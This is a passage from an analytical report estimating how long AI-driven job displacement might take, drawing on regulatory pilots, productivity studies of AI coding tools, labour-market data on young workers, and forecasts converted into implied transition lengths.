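Governments can also give permission in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), describes a pilot that began on 5 October, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients who haven't seen a doctor. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions after the system makes them, and from then on they check a sample each week. Utah had already allowed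 another company's AI to renew prescriptions for almost 200 common medicines for long-term conditions.

The stages depend on the number of patients rather than on elapsed time, so they could pass quickly. A service with 20 patients a day would reach the last stage, which starts after 500 patients, in 25 days. Most prescriptions would then involve no physician, whereas a rule requiring a professional's signature would keep a person involved in every one. If other regulators copied this design, AI would get permission sooner the more people used it. But acne creams are among the lowest-risk prescriptions, and a regulator would probably want far more than 500 patients before letting AI prescribe heart medicines unsupervised. Utah's approval also doesn't apply in the other 49 states.

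Barnett and colleagues doubt that rules can hold back a technology with large and immediate advantages. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas could replace it, but kept building nuclear weapons because those had no close substitute. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years. They say the benefits of human cloning, an apparent exception, would take many decades to arrive. An opinion piece on the technology site GeekWire argues more mildly that institutions do slow AI down, but only for a time.

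Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed path and argues that people can choose which kinds to develop first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that organized opposition could slow the use of AI, however capable it is. But forecasting how long the transition lasts doesn't require deciding whether full automation is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues concede that rules can delay a technology, and rules that delayed AI by 15 years in medicine but not at all in advertising would lengthen the transition even if both fields ended up fully automated.

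### Competition from new firms

A firm that puts off using AI may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Barnett and colleagues expect companies that ignore automation to struggle until they are forced to adapt, and countries that ignore it to fall far behind. New firms can skip reorganizing, since they have no old departments to merge or staff to retrain. The port of Felixstowe overtook the old British ports in the same way, because it had no registered dockworkers to protect.

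Without competition, an employer can keep workers long after a machine could replace them. Semafor reports that the United States still had 340,000 telephone switchboard operators in the 1950s. Phasing them out took at least six decades from the invention of automatic switching. Telephone companies thought customers would find dialing a chore, and operators also took messages and chatted with callers. AT&T ran most of the American network, so an unhappy customer could rarely move to a rival that had automated.

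But competition is slow when customers are slow to switch. Suppose AI-first insurers have 1% of the market and double their share every two years, which would be unusually fast growth for an insurer. They would reach 10% after almost 7 years and 50% after about 11. Established insurers might copy them well before that, so the threat of competition could change the industry sooner than the newcomers' own growth would.

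Software gives some evidence on this, because AI has made it much easier for newcomers to write apps. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has increased overall since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome browser's store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data don't show whether new apps are worse than earlier ones or customers need longer to discover them. Either way, the many new competitors haven't yet taken many customers from the old ones.

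### From tasks to jobs

AI takes over tasks, and most jobs contain several. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes much knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". A software engineer decides what to build, writes and debugs the code, then tests it, fits it into the customer's systems and takes responsibility for it. AI speeds up the middle step, writing and debugging code, which Narayanan estimates was only about a third of the work to begin with.

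The share of the job that AI speeds up limits how much a firm can gain. If writing code takes a third of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes two-thirds plus a thirtieth of the time it used to, or 70%. An engineer can then produce 43% more, and a firm that wants the same amount of software needs 30% fewer engineers. Even if AI wrote code instantly and for free, the firm would need only a third fewer.

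Demirer and colleagues have the best data on this. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on the use of AI tools by more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The two had been about equally active over the previous 12 weeks. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI.

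The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task away and come back with the result. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes, by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents took it to 180%. The effect shrank at each stage closer to the finished product:

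| Measure of output | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times as many |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times as many |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times as many |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times as many |

These numbers fit Narayanan's estimate well. If a third of the work goes 2.8 times faster, output rises by 27%, close to the 30% increase in releases. The match may be partly coincidence, since commits aren't a direct measure of coding speed.

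Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI's output can stand in for human effort at the next stage, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. They get 0.25, where zero would mean that AI's output is useless without matching human effort and 1 or more would mean that AI alone could raise output without limit. In a simplified version with a single stage, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, give the two equal weight, and set both to 1 at first. Then

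output = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is the most that extra code can add unless people put more effort into review.

The study doesn't measure jobs, and it leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. It also measures effects soon after developers adopted the tools, so it misses the gains from reorganizing a team around them. Demirer and colleagues note that AI may come to need less review or take over the later stages. A 30% increase in releases per developer is a large change over a few years. If other occupations saw the same gain and demand for their output stayed the same, employers would need 23% fewer people.

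Customers usually want more of something when it gets cheaper. In a simple model, a 43% productivity gain cuts the price in proportion, and the effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. Jobs fall by 16% if the elasticity is 0.5, stay the same if it is 1, and rise by 43% if it is 2. Narayanan estimates that employment in software engineering has grown roughly 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, while each new wave of tools multiplied what an engineer could do.

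Other occupations have held up too. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but Prospect reports that it has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. According to Narayanan, the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, even though AI was close to matching them almost a decade ago. These cases show that a job may survive even when AI does its central task well. But they leave out occupations that collapsed, such as dock work, where trade couldn't grow fast enough to make up for the labor that containers saved.

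Narayanan also notes that more than twenty years ago, demand for programmers who only code and debug began to diverge from demand for software engineers, who also decide what to build and are accountable for the result. Narayanan predicts the same split in other fields, so people with the narrower jobs could lose them within a few years while the profession as a whole grows.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the two main questions in the debate are when AI will do many tasks reliably and how strong job creation will be. Among people who expect AI to reach that level of reliability within 5 to 10 years, Carnegie distinguishes "the excited", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, from "the alarmed", such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The alarmed doubt that demand will grow fast enough or that new work will replace the old.

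The strongest reason for alarm is that AI may learn the new work too. Robusto (2025), in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, calls this "plasticity". A steam engine could do only what its designers built it for, so the jobs it created lasted for decades. Developers can retrain an AI model for new tasks, including those that AI has created. Robusto applies this to a 2023 McKinsey forecast that automation would take over about 30% of hours worked in the United States by 2030, but that new work would make up for most of the loss. If AI can do much of the new work, it will make up for less. Erdil and colleagues agree with Narayanan about the near future. They expect engineers to move into planning, testing and coordination, and think that software engineering may be one of the first white-collar jobs AI changes and one of the last it replaces entirely.

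Growth in demand can hide how far a transition has gone. Suppose AI does a share s of the work in an occupation for free, the price falls in proportion, and customers always spend the same total amount. Each unit then needs only 1 − s as much labor, but customers buy 1/(1 − s) times as many units. Employment therefore stays the same even when AI does 99% of the work, and falls to zero only when AI does all of it. In practice, demand for something like translation won't grow 100-fold, so the real decline would be less abrupt. But steady employment today is only weak evidence that the job losses, if they come, will be spread over a long time. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that effects may arrive gradually "at first" and still not follow the path of earlier technologies.

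Economists' models differ on how hard the remaining human tasks hold back output. In lecture slides, Autor (2026), in *LAIbor Economics*, describes the arrival of transformative AI as a phase transition. Before it, some tasks are bottlenecks that only people can do. With one group of workers, the formula is

output = C^(1−α) × L^α

where C is the amount of computing, L the number of workers in bottleneck tasks and α the share of those tasks. If α is 0.3, ten times as much computing raises output fivefold, and pay in the bottleneck tasks rises fivefold as well. With Demirer and colleagues' elasticity, the same increase on the AI side would raise output by about a quarter. Both models say that people remain valuable as long as some necessary task is beyond AI, and both leave open how long that lasts.

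### Robots for physical work

Barnett and colleagues illustrate full automation with a robot that cleans a room. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a company could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. Robusto adds that earlier technologies mostly changed either physical or mental work, while AI is affecting both. Physical tasks look safe partly because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier for computers than movement, but Robusto thinks they may not stay safe.

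Every robot has to be built, though, and a robot's mistake, such as dropping a patient, does more harm than a badly written email. The self-driving car, Narayanan's example of slow learning in the real world, is itself a robot. Once the machines work, production needn't be slow. If robot output doubled each year, the world would go from a tenth of the robots it eventually needs to nine-tenths in about 3 years. At 30% annual growth, that would take a little over 8 years.

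How long it takes for robots to work well may affect the length of the transition more than how fast factories can build them. Suppose office work and physical work each account for half of the eventual displacement, and each takes 10 years, but the midpoint for physical work comes 15 years later. The whole transition then lasts about 21 years. If useful robots never arrived, total displacement would be half as large and the transition would last 10 years, because the length counts only the jobs that AI eventually displaces. Two forecasters who agree about every office job can therefore differ by more than a decade on the length if only one of them expects useful robots.

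### Why job losses may wait for a recession

Firms may have reliable, cheap and legal AI and still put off cutting jobs until a downturn. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, studied middle-skill jobs made up largely of routine tasks, whose share of employment had been shrinking for 35 years. They found that essentially all the job losses in these occupations happened in downturns. These losses also accounted for total employment recovering more slowly than output after recent recessions.

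A likely reason is that when orders are down, reorganizing costs a firm less and managers can justify layoffs more easily. Narayanan's keynote suggests this may be happening with AI. In every case of supposed AI layoffs that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at, the company was under financial pressure. They conclude that AI was a more convenient explanation. But the same pattern would appear if some firms were using a bad year to make changes that AI had already made possible.

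If AI displacement is bunched in this way, the length of the transition depends on when recessions happen. A transition of size 20% would displace about 27 million Americans between its 10% and 90% points. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is 1.4 million a year. If it all happened in three recessions of 18 months each, it would average 6 million a year during those recessions, more than the 5.5 million average for the 5-year transition. If a third of the losses came in each recession, in 2030, 2037 and 2048, the transition would take about 18 years. With the same AI but the last recession in 2040, it would take about 10 years.

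The period Jaimovich and Siu studied contains only a handful of recessions, and they measured net employment, not the gross displacement used here to define the transition's length. The automation they studied was also much less capable than the AI considered here, and firms might not wait for a recession if the cost saving were very large. But their finding is a reason not to read too much into calm years, since firms could postpone many changes during a decade without a recession and then make them all at once.

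### Why the slowest step sets the length

Employers can cut a job only when every step it depends on is finished. Suppose AI becomes reliable enough for the jobs it will eventually displace over 5 years centered on 2030, and firms and regulators adapt to it over 20 years centered on 2040. If jobs go through both processes in the same order, displacement follows the slower one. It reaches 10% of those jobs in 2030 and 90% in 2050, so it lasts 20 years, longer than the 12.5-year average of the two processes. Making AI reliable within 1 year instead of 5, still centered on 2030, wouldn't change either date. If firms and regulators took 10 years instead of 20, the transition would last 10 years. With the original 5 and 20 years, it would last almost 19 years even if the order of jobs in one process were unrelated to the order in the other.

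Many steps can overlap. Firms can organize their data while developers improve reliability and power companies build more capacity. New firms can start at any point, and lawmakers can write rules before AI is ready. Other steps have to wait. Utah's regulators needed a working system before they could test it on patients. Insurers can't easily put a price on AI's mistakes until they have a record of them, and a firm has reason to delay an expensive reorganization if it expects a much better system next year.

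The total time depends on how much the steps overlap. Suppose that, for one job, reliability takes 2 years, a regulator's trial takes 3, and reorganization takes 4. One after another, they take 9 years. If the firm starts reorganizing when the trial begins, they take 6, and cutting the trial to 1 year would save no time. AI that speeds up research, or even writes its own installation software, shortens the transition only when it speeds up a step that is delaying completion.

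Those totals give the date of a single job loss. The transition's length depends on how much the totals differ between jobs, because a delay that is the same for every job delays the start without changing the length. If translation agencies finish in 6 years and hospitals in 26, the extra 20 years come from steps that hospitals face and translation agencies don't, such as licensing and safety trials. Finding the steps where occupations differ most is therefore more useful for forecasting the length than estimating how long each step takes on average.

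## What data up to December 2026 show about speed

By late 2026 nearly half of employed Americans used AI for their jobs, and the unemployment rate was 4%. Surveys of AI use go back far enough for researchers to estimate how fast it is spreading. There is less evidence on displacement, and economists disagree about whether AI has caused any of the changes they see.

### How many people and firms use AI

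The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track generative AI use with a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In the third quarter of 2024, 33.3% of employed respondents used generative AI for their jobs, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The share reached 40.7% in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026, according to Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026).

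Generative AI was still used in only 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Workers' estimates of the time it saves them rose from 1.6% of all work hours to 2.2%, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week.

Estimates of the share of workers who use AI daily vary by nearly a factor of two. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives 15% in May 2026, while Quasa's *Survey* (2026) reports 29% from a SurveyMonkey poll in July. The SurveyMonkey figure is higher than the 28% of employees who used AI at least once a week in a Gallup study described in Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026).

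Part of the difference comes from who answered and when. SurveyMonkey polled students as well as workers, while Gallup's study ran for two years and may include older answers. Wording matters too, because some people think only of chatbots and forget the AI built into other software. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three of these surveys, one of which shows use at work falling while the other two show it rising toward 50%. Growth rates are therefore meaningful only when calculated from a single survey.

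Firms report much less AI use than workers do. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) used a Census Bureau survey and found that 3.7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023. The share was about 9% by the middle of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the reported share jumped. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Joining the two series would make the change of question look like a burst of adoption.

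*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms and 41% of workers used AI at the end of 2025. Firm size explains some of this gap, because most firms are small and larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that the 18% of firms that used AI around the turn of the year employed 32% of workers. In August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest used AI, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. The rest of the gap probably includes people who use a chatbot at work even though their employer hasn't adopted AI.

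### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, which processes pay for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked a fixed set of ADP's client firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, then compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

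Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% from its 2022 level, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread displacement.

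The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. After 2022, young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, but firms hired fewer young workers into those jobs. Under the definition used here, these missing hires count as displacement if AI caused them, even though nobody lost a job.

The effect on employment also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which people hand tasks over to AI from those in which they work alongside it. Employment of the youngest workers was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, and this effect shrank steadily with age. Working alongside AI had no clear effect on the youngest workers' employment.

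The shortfall is small compared with the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 held about 7.4% of the jobs in ADP's data in 2022, and about 57% of those were in the two most exposed groups. If AI caused the entire gap, it had displaced

0.074 × 0.57 × (1.10 − 0.89) ≈ 0.9%

of the jobs in the sample. The national figure would be lower, because exposed occupations are overrepresented at ADP's clients.

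### How much of the gap is due to AI

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet, whose work is reviewed by the think tank Brookings, found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI started to fall that year, and argued that interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. The adjustment barely changed the gap between the most and least exposed young workers, which was 17.8 points instead of 17.9, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. However, their measure of how occupations respond to rates predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office hiring.

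If firms hired too many office workers in the pandemic and then corrected, that would explain only part of the decline. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had undone the boom by November 2022, and a simple correction would have stopped there. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also makes little difference.

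Education is harder to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, and leaves it only marginally significant. If the pandemic damaged students' training, this adjustment correctly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But if AI mostly replaces knowledge people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. We can't tell from the data which case is true, so 9 and 18 points are best treated as a range.

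ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative. From 2022 to 2024 the most exposed young workers fell behind by 13 points in ADP's data but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's nationally representative American Community Survey, and the margin of error on the survey estimate includes zero. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial firms, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference.

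### What other studies find

The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites similar results for hiring in the United States and Britain. But in Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

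*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the US government's monthly household survey to test whether unemployment rose among recent graduates. It compares recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with those of earlier summers, and with older graduates and young people without degrees. None of these comparisons showed a significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking added almost two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

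These results can be consistent with ADP's. A graduate who fails to get a job as a programmer and becomes a restaurant manager isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. In that case AI has displaced work, and the graduate has already adjusted.

The Budget Lab at Yale University measures how quickly the mix of occupations changes. If clerks went from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses from 5% to 7%, the mix would have shifted by two points. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the mix as broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The later Brookings review reports that the mix has changed about as fast as it did after 1984, when commercial computers were spreading, and after 1996, when the internet was. In October 2026 the Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes'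 *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This measure would largely miss the pattern in ADP's data, though, because an occupation that hires fewer beginners but keeps its experienced staff hardly changes as a share of all jobs.

Layoffs are the most visible kind of displacement, and there have been few. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and 0.12% of the labor force in total. Lichtenberg reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) that the bank expects the current pattern of little hiring and little firing to last another year.

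Goldman's total could be too high or too low. Brookings points out that blaming AI for layoffs is less embarrassing for a chief executive than admitting to having hired too many people, and a Metaculus forecaster doubts that AI caused most of the job losses companies attribute to it. But the total leaves out jobs that firms cut without mentioning AI and every vacancy they chose not to fill.

National job figures are too noisy to show how fast an AI transition is moving. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), and cut 6,000 in November, according to HRD America. That swing was more than 30 times Goldman's monthly average for AI layoffs. Unemployment fell to 4% in November despite the job cuts, because the labor force shrank. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest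 that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

### What early growth reveals about length

On a logistic path, a forecaster can estimate the length of a transition from its early growth without knowing how large it will be. Let S be the size and D the share of jobs displaced so far, so D = S × a, where a is the fraction of the eventual displacement that has happened. The growth rate of D is

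growth rate = κ × (1 − a)

S cancels out, so the length is the same whether AI eventually displaces 5% of jobs or 50%. While the displaced share a is small relative to S, its growth rate is almost exactly κ. If a doubles every year in that early period, κ is ln 2, or 0.69, and the length is 4.39 / 0.69, or about 6.3 years.

Suppose AI has displaced 0.1% of jobs, a little less than Goldman's count, and that share doubles every year at first:

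| Eventual size | Years until the start (10%) | Length (10% to 90%) | Peak flow, share of workers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 | 6.3 years | 0.9% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 6.3 years | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5.8 | 6.3 years | 8.7% |

The size affects when the transition starts and how many people it displaces in the worst year. The same early data are therefore better evidence of how long the transition lasts than of when it starts, the reverse of what most people in the public debate assume.

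Nobody has a reliable series for displacement, but the calculation can be tried on data about AI use. The table below shows a logistic curve fitted to the first and last values of each series, assuming that the series eventually reaches 100%.

| Measure | Change | Speed κ | Implied length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% to 9%, September 2023 to mid-2025 | 0.53 | 8 years |
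| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 33% to 45%, Q3 2024 to Q2 2026 | 0.29 | 15 years |
| Work hours involving generative AI | 4.1% to 6.3%, Q3 2024 to Q2 2026 | 0.26 | 17 years |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% to 2.2%, Q3 2024 to Q2 2026 | 0.19 | 24 years |

The implied transition lengths range from 8 to 24 years, and the measures that most directly track labor savings grow most slowly. Firms can adopt AI much faster than their workers find ways to save time with it. If that continues, a forecaster who relies on the number of firms using AI will underestimate how long the transition lasts.

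However, the estimates depend heavily on the start date and the assumed final level of use. Use by workers was flat for the first three quarters of the series, and starting the calculation in early 2025 cuts the implied length from 15 years to about 10. The final level matters because 45% isn't early on the curve. If use levels off at 60% of workers, the same data imply about 9 years.

### Why the growth rate can mislead

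AI use can grow without displacing anyone. In a study by Demirer and colleagues, programmers wrote far more code with AI but released only a little more software. Workers who save an hour may spend it on other tasks or go home early, and their employer may not notice.

The gap in young workers' employment is a closer measure of displacement, but its growth doesn't look exponential. It widened to 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, about 5.6 points a year, and then by 4 points in the next 11 months, about 4.4 points a year. Allowing for rounding, the pace has held steady or slowed slightly. The recent pace would imply a transition of about 14 years if the gap eventually reached 100%, or about 5 years if it levelled off at 25%.

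The gap may level off because everyone in the 22 to 25 age group leaves it within four years. If firms cut their hiring of young workers once and kept it at the lower level, the gap would widen for about four years, as people hired under the old policy turned 26, and then stop. November 2022 to June 2026 is a little over three and a half years, so a gap that widened steadily over that period could come from a single early change in hiring. A test would be whether the gap keeps growing after 2026 and spreads to workers in their late twenties and thirties. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the ADP figures every month, showed only muted signs of this in October 2026 for workers up to age 34.

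The rate at which a technology spreads can also change over time. Electric motors spread fastest in their first decade, while the spread of containers sped up only after the first decade. Executives in seven countries expected little further growth in the number of firms using AI. They forecast that a net 4% of firms would go from using no AI to using some over the following three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

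Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects a long series of staggered transitions, some of them rapid. Single roles would change quickly, but the whole economy would take years and probably decades. Early growth would then come from the first few occupations and make the whole transition look faster than it is. In the earlier example, each occupation needs 5 years and the midpoints are spread evenly over 20. When 1% of the eventual displacement has happened, the total is growing at a rate of 0.81 a year, which implies a length of about 5.5 years, but the actual length is 16.

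Finally, small shares are hard to measure. Suppose AI's displacement truly doubles from 0.4% of jobs to 0.8% in a year, and each estimate could be off by 0.2 points. A researcher might see no growth, from 0.6% to 0.6%, or a fivefold rise, from 0.2% to 1.0%. The fivefold rise would imply a transition lasting 2.7 years, while no growth would imply that nothing is happening. Real estimates are no more precise than this. The American Community Survey's figure for the most exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 is consistent with anything from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain.

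### Whether the transition has started

The data don't yet establish a start date for the transition, partly because researchers place the first effects of AI in different years. Job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022. In an update last February, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, with their fullest set of controls, the decline for young workers became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to other causes. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough people use AI at work to detect its effects on graduates.

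Whether a transition has started also depends on its eventual size. If AI caused the whole shortfall of young workers, it had displaced at most about 0.9% of jobs by June 2026, and any transition that eventually displaces less than 9% of jobs would have started. Adjusting for education halves the shortfall and lowers that limit to about 4.5%. A transition that eventually displaces 20% of jobs starts at 2%, so it would not have started. Measured in hours instead of jobs, it would have, because people say AI already saves them 2.2% of work hours.

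How soon displacement could reach 2% of jobs depends almost entirely on how fast it grows. The shortfall grew by about 0.2% of jobs in the year to June 2026. At that steady pace, and only if it spread beyond the youngest workers, displacement would reach 2% around the end of 2031. If displacement doubled every year instead, it would reach 2% in the second half of 2027.

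## What forecasters expect, and how to build a forecast of length

Most published forecasts give the date of a milestone or the number of jobs in some future year, rather than the length of the transition. But if we assume a final level, we can estimate the length from two points on the same forecast path, as with electric motors.

### Converting forecasts of jobs and AI use

On the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can predict how US employment will compare with its 2025 level. On 5 December 2026 the median forecasts were no change by 2027, a 0.9% fall by 2030 and a 2.2% fall by 2035. The 2035 forecast has changed over time. The Hub's main page has shown a 4% fall, and Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported a 3% fall in the first round, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 3%. Forecasters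 aren't sure that employment will fall, since the middle half of the December forecast for 2035 runs from an 11.3% fall to a 4.5% rise.

Falling birth rates also contribute to the decline by slowing employment growth, so Metaculus asks what would happen if AI stayed at roughly its 2026 level. In that case, the medians are 0.9% above the 2025 level in 2030 and 0.7% above it in 2035. The difference between the two sets of medians suggests that further AI progress removes 1.8% of jobs by 2030 and 2.9% by 2035. Those two points imply a transition of about 40 years if AI eventually removes 20% of jobs, or about 24 years if it removes only 5%.

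These lengths are probably overestimates. The Hub forecasts net employment, so new jobs offset some of the displacement, and the subtraction leaves out the future effects of today's AI. The forecasts also stop in 2035, so someone who expects a 5-year transition to begin in 2036 would give almost the same answers as someone who expects none.

One forecaster quoted by Metaculus expects AI to change the economy faster than almost anything before it, but still expects job losses to be surprisingly slow in some ways. The forecaster's example is photo processing, where employment took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although the technology behind the job was nearly obsolete. The transition length implied by that halving depends on how many of the jobs had already gone by 2010. It would be about 9 years if a tenth had gone, 20 if half had, and more than 30 if nearly all had. Digital cameras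 had been on sale for over a decade by 2010, so 9 years is the least likely of these.

The Hub's forecasts for individual occupations suggest that they will decline at different times. In the median forecast, software developers lose 10.4% of their jobs by 2035, with almost two-thirds of that loss by 2030. Lawyers and law clerks lose 5.2%, with only a tenth of it by 2030. Laborers and movers lose 6.5%, with a little over a quarter of it by 2030. One professional forecaster points out in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* that removing 7 million such jobs would take a great many robots.

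Forecasters expect AI use to spread much faster than jobs disappear. Their median forecasts for the share of workers who use AI daily are 52% in 2030 and 67% in 2035, up from 15% in May 2026. A logistic curve through all three points levels off at about 68% and has a length of about 7 years. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the share of US work hours that AI would assist. Their answers, as given in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, were 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, which implies a length of about 13 years if the share eventually reaches 100%.

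Other forecasts need more assumptions:

- The consultancy McKinsey's research arm estimates that about 11 million American workers may need to move to new jobs over a decade, or 6 to 16 million depending on how fast employers adopt automation. As Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, count only workers in declining occupations, the total leaves out people displaced from growing ones. Eleven million is 0.65% of the labor force a year, the average rate in the middle of a 25-year transition of size 20%.
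- Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* gives one point. The shortfall of young workers supplies another, because it means that AI had displaced at most 0.9% of jobs by mid-2026.
- Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model three paths for 2026 to 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in mid-2026, or about 4.4% of cognitive hours if those make up half the total.
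- *AI Employment Futures*, a personal web page, lists a Metaculus index of automatable jobs that falls 12% by 2030 and 67% by 2035. That is far steeper than anything on the Hub, so it deserves little weight.

| Forecast | Path | Assumed final level | Implied length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, jobs lost to further AI progress | 1.8% in 2030, 2.9% in 2035 | 5% to 20% | 24 to 40 years |
| Ramírez and colleagues, workers needing new jobs | 6 to 16 million in ten years | 20% | 17 to 45 years |
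| LEAP experts, work hours assisted by AI | 4% in 2025, 18% in 2030 | 100% | 13 years |
| Forrester, jobs lost | at most 0.9% in mid-2026, 6% in 2030 | 20% | 9 years or less |
| *AI Employment Futures*, automatable jobs lost | 12% in 2030, 67% in 2035 | 100% | 8 years |
| Metaculus, workers using AI daily | 15% in 2026, 52% in 2030, 67% in 2035 | 68% | 7 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 2% to 4% in mid-2026, almost half in 2030 | 100% | 5 to 7 years |

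Most of the spread comes from differences in what the rows measure. The extreme scenario isn't a forecast. Korinek and colleagues found that the median American adult's expectations fit their middle scenario, in which cognitive employment falls 4% by 2030.

### The seventy-year gap in surveys of AI researchers

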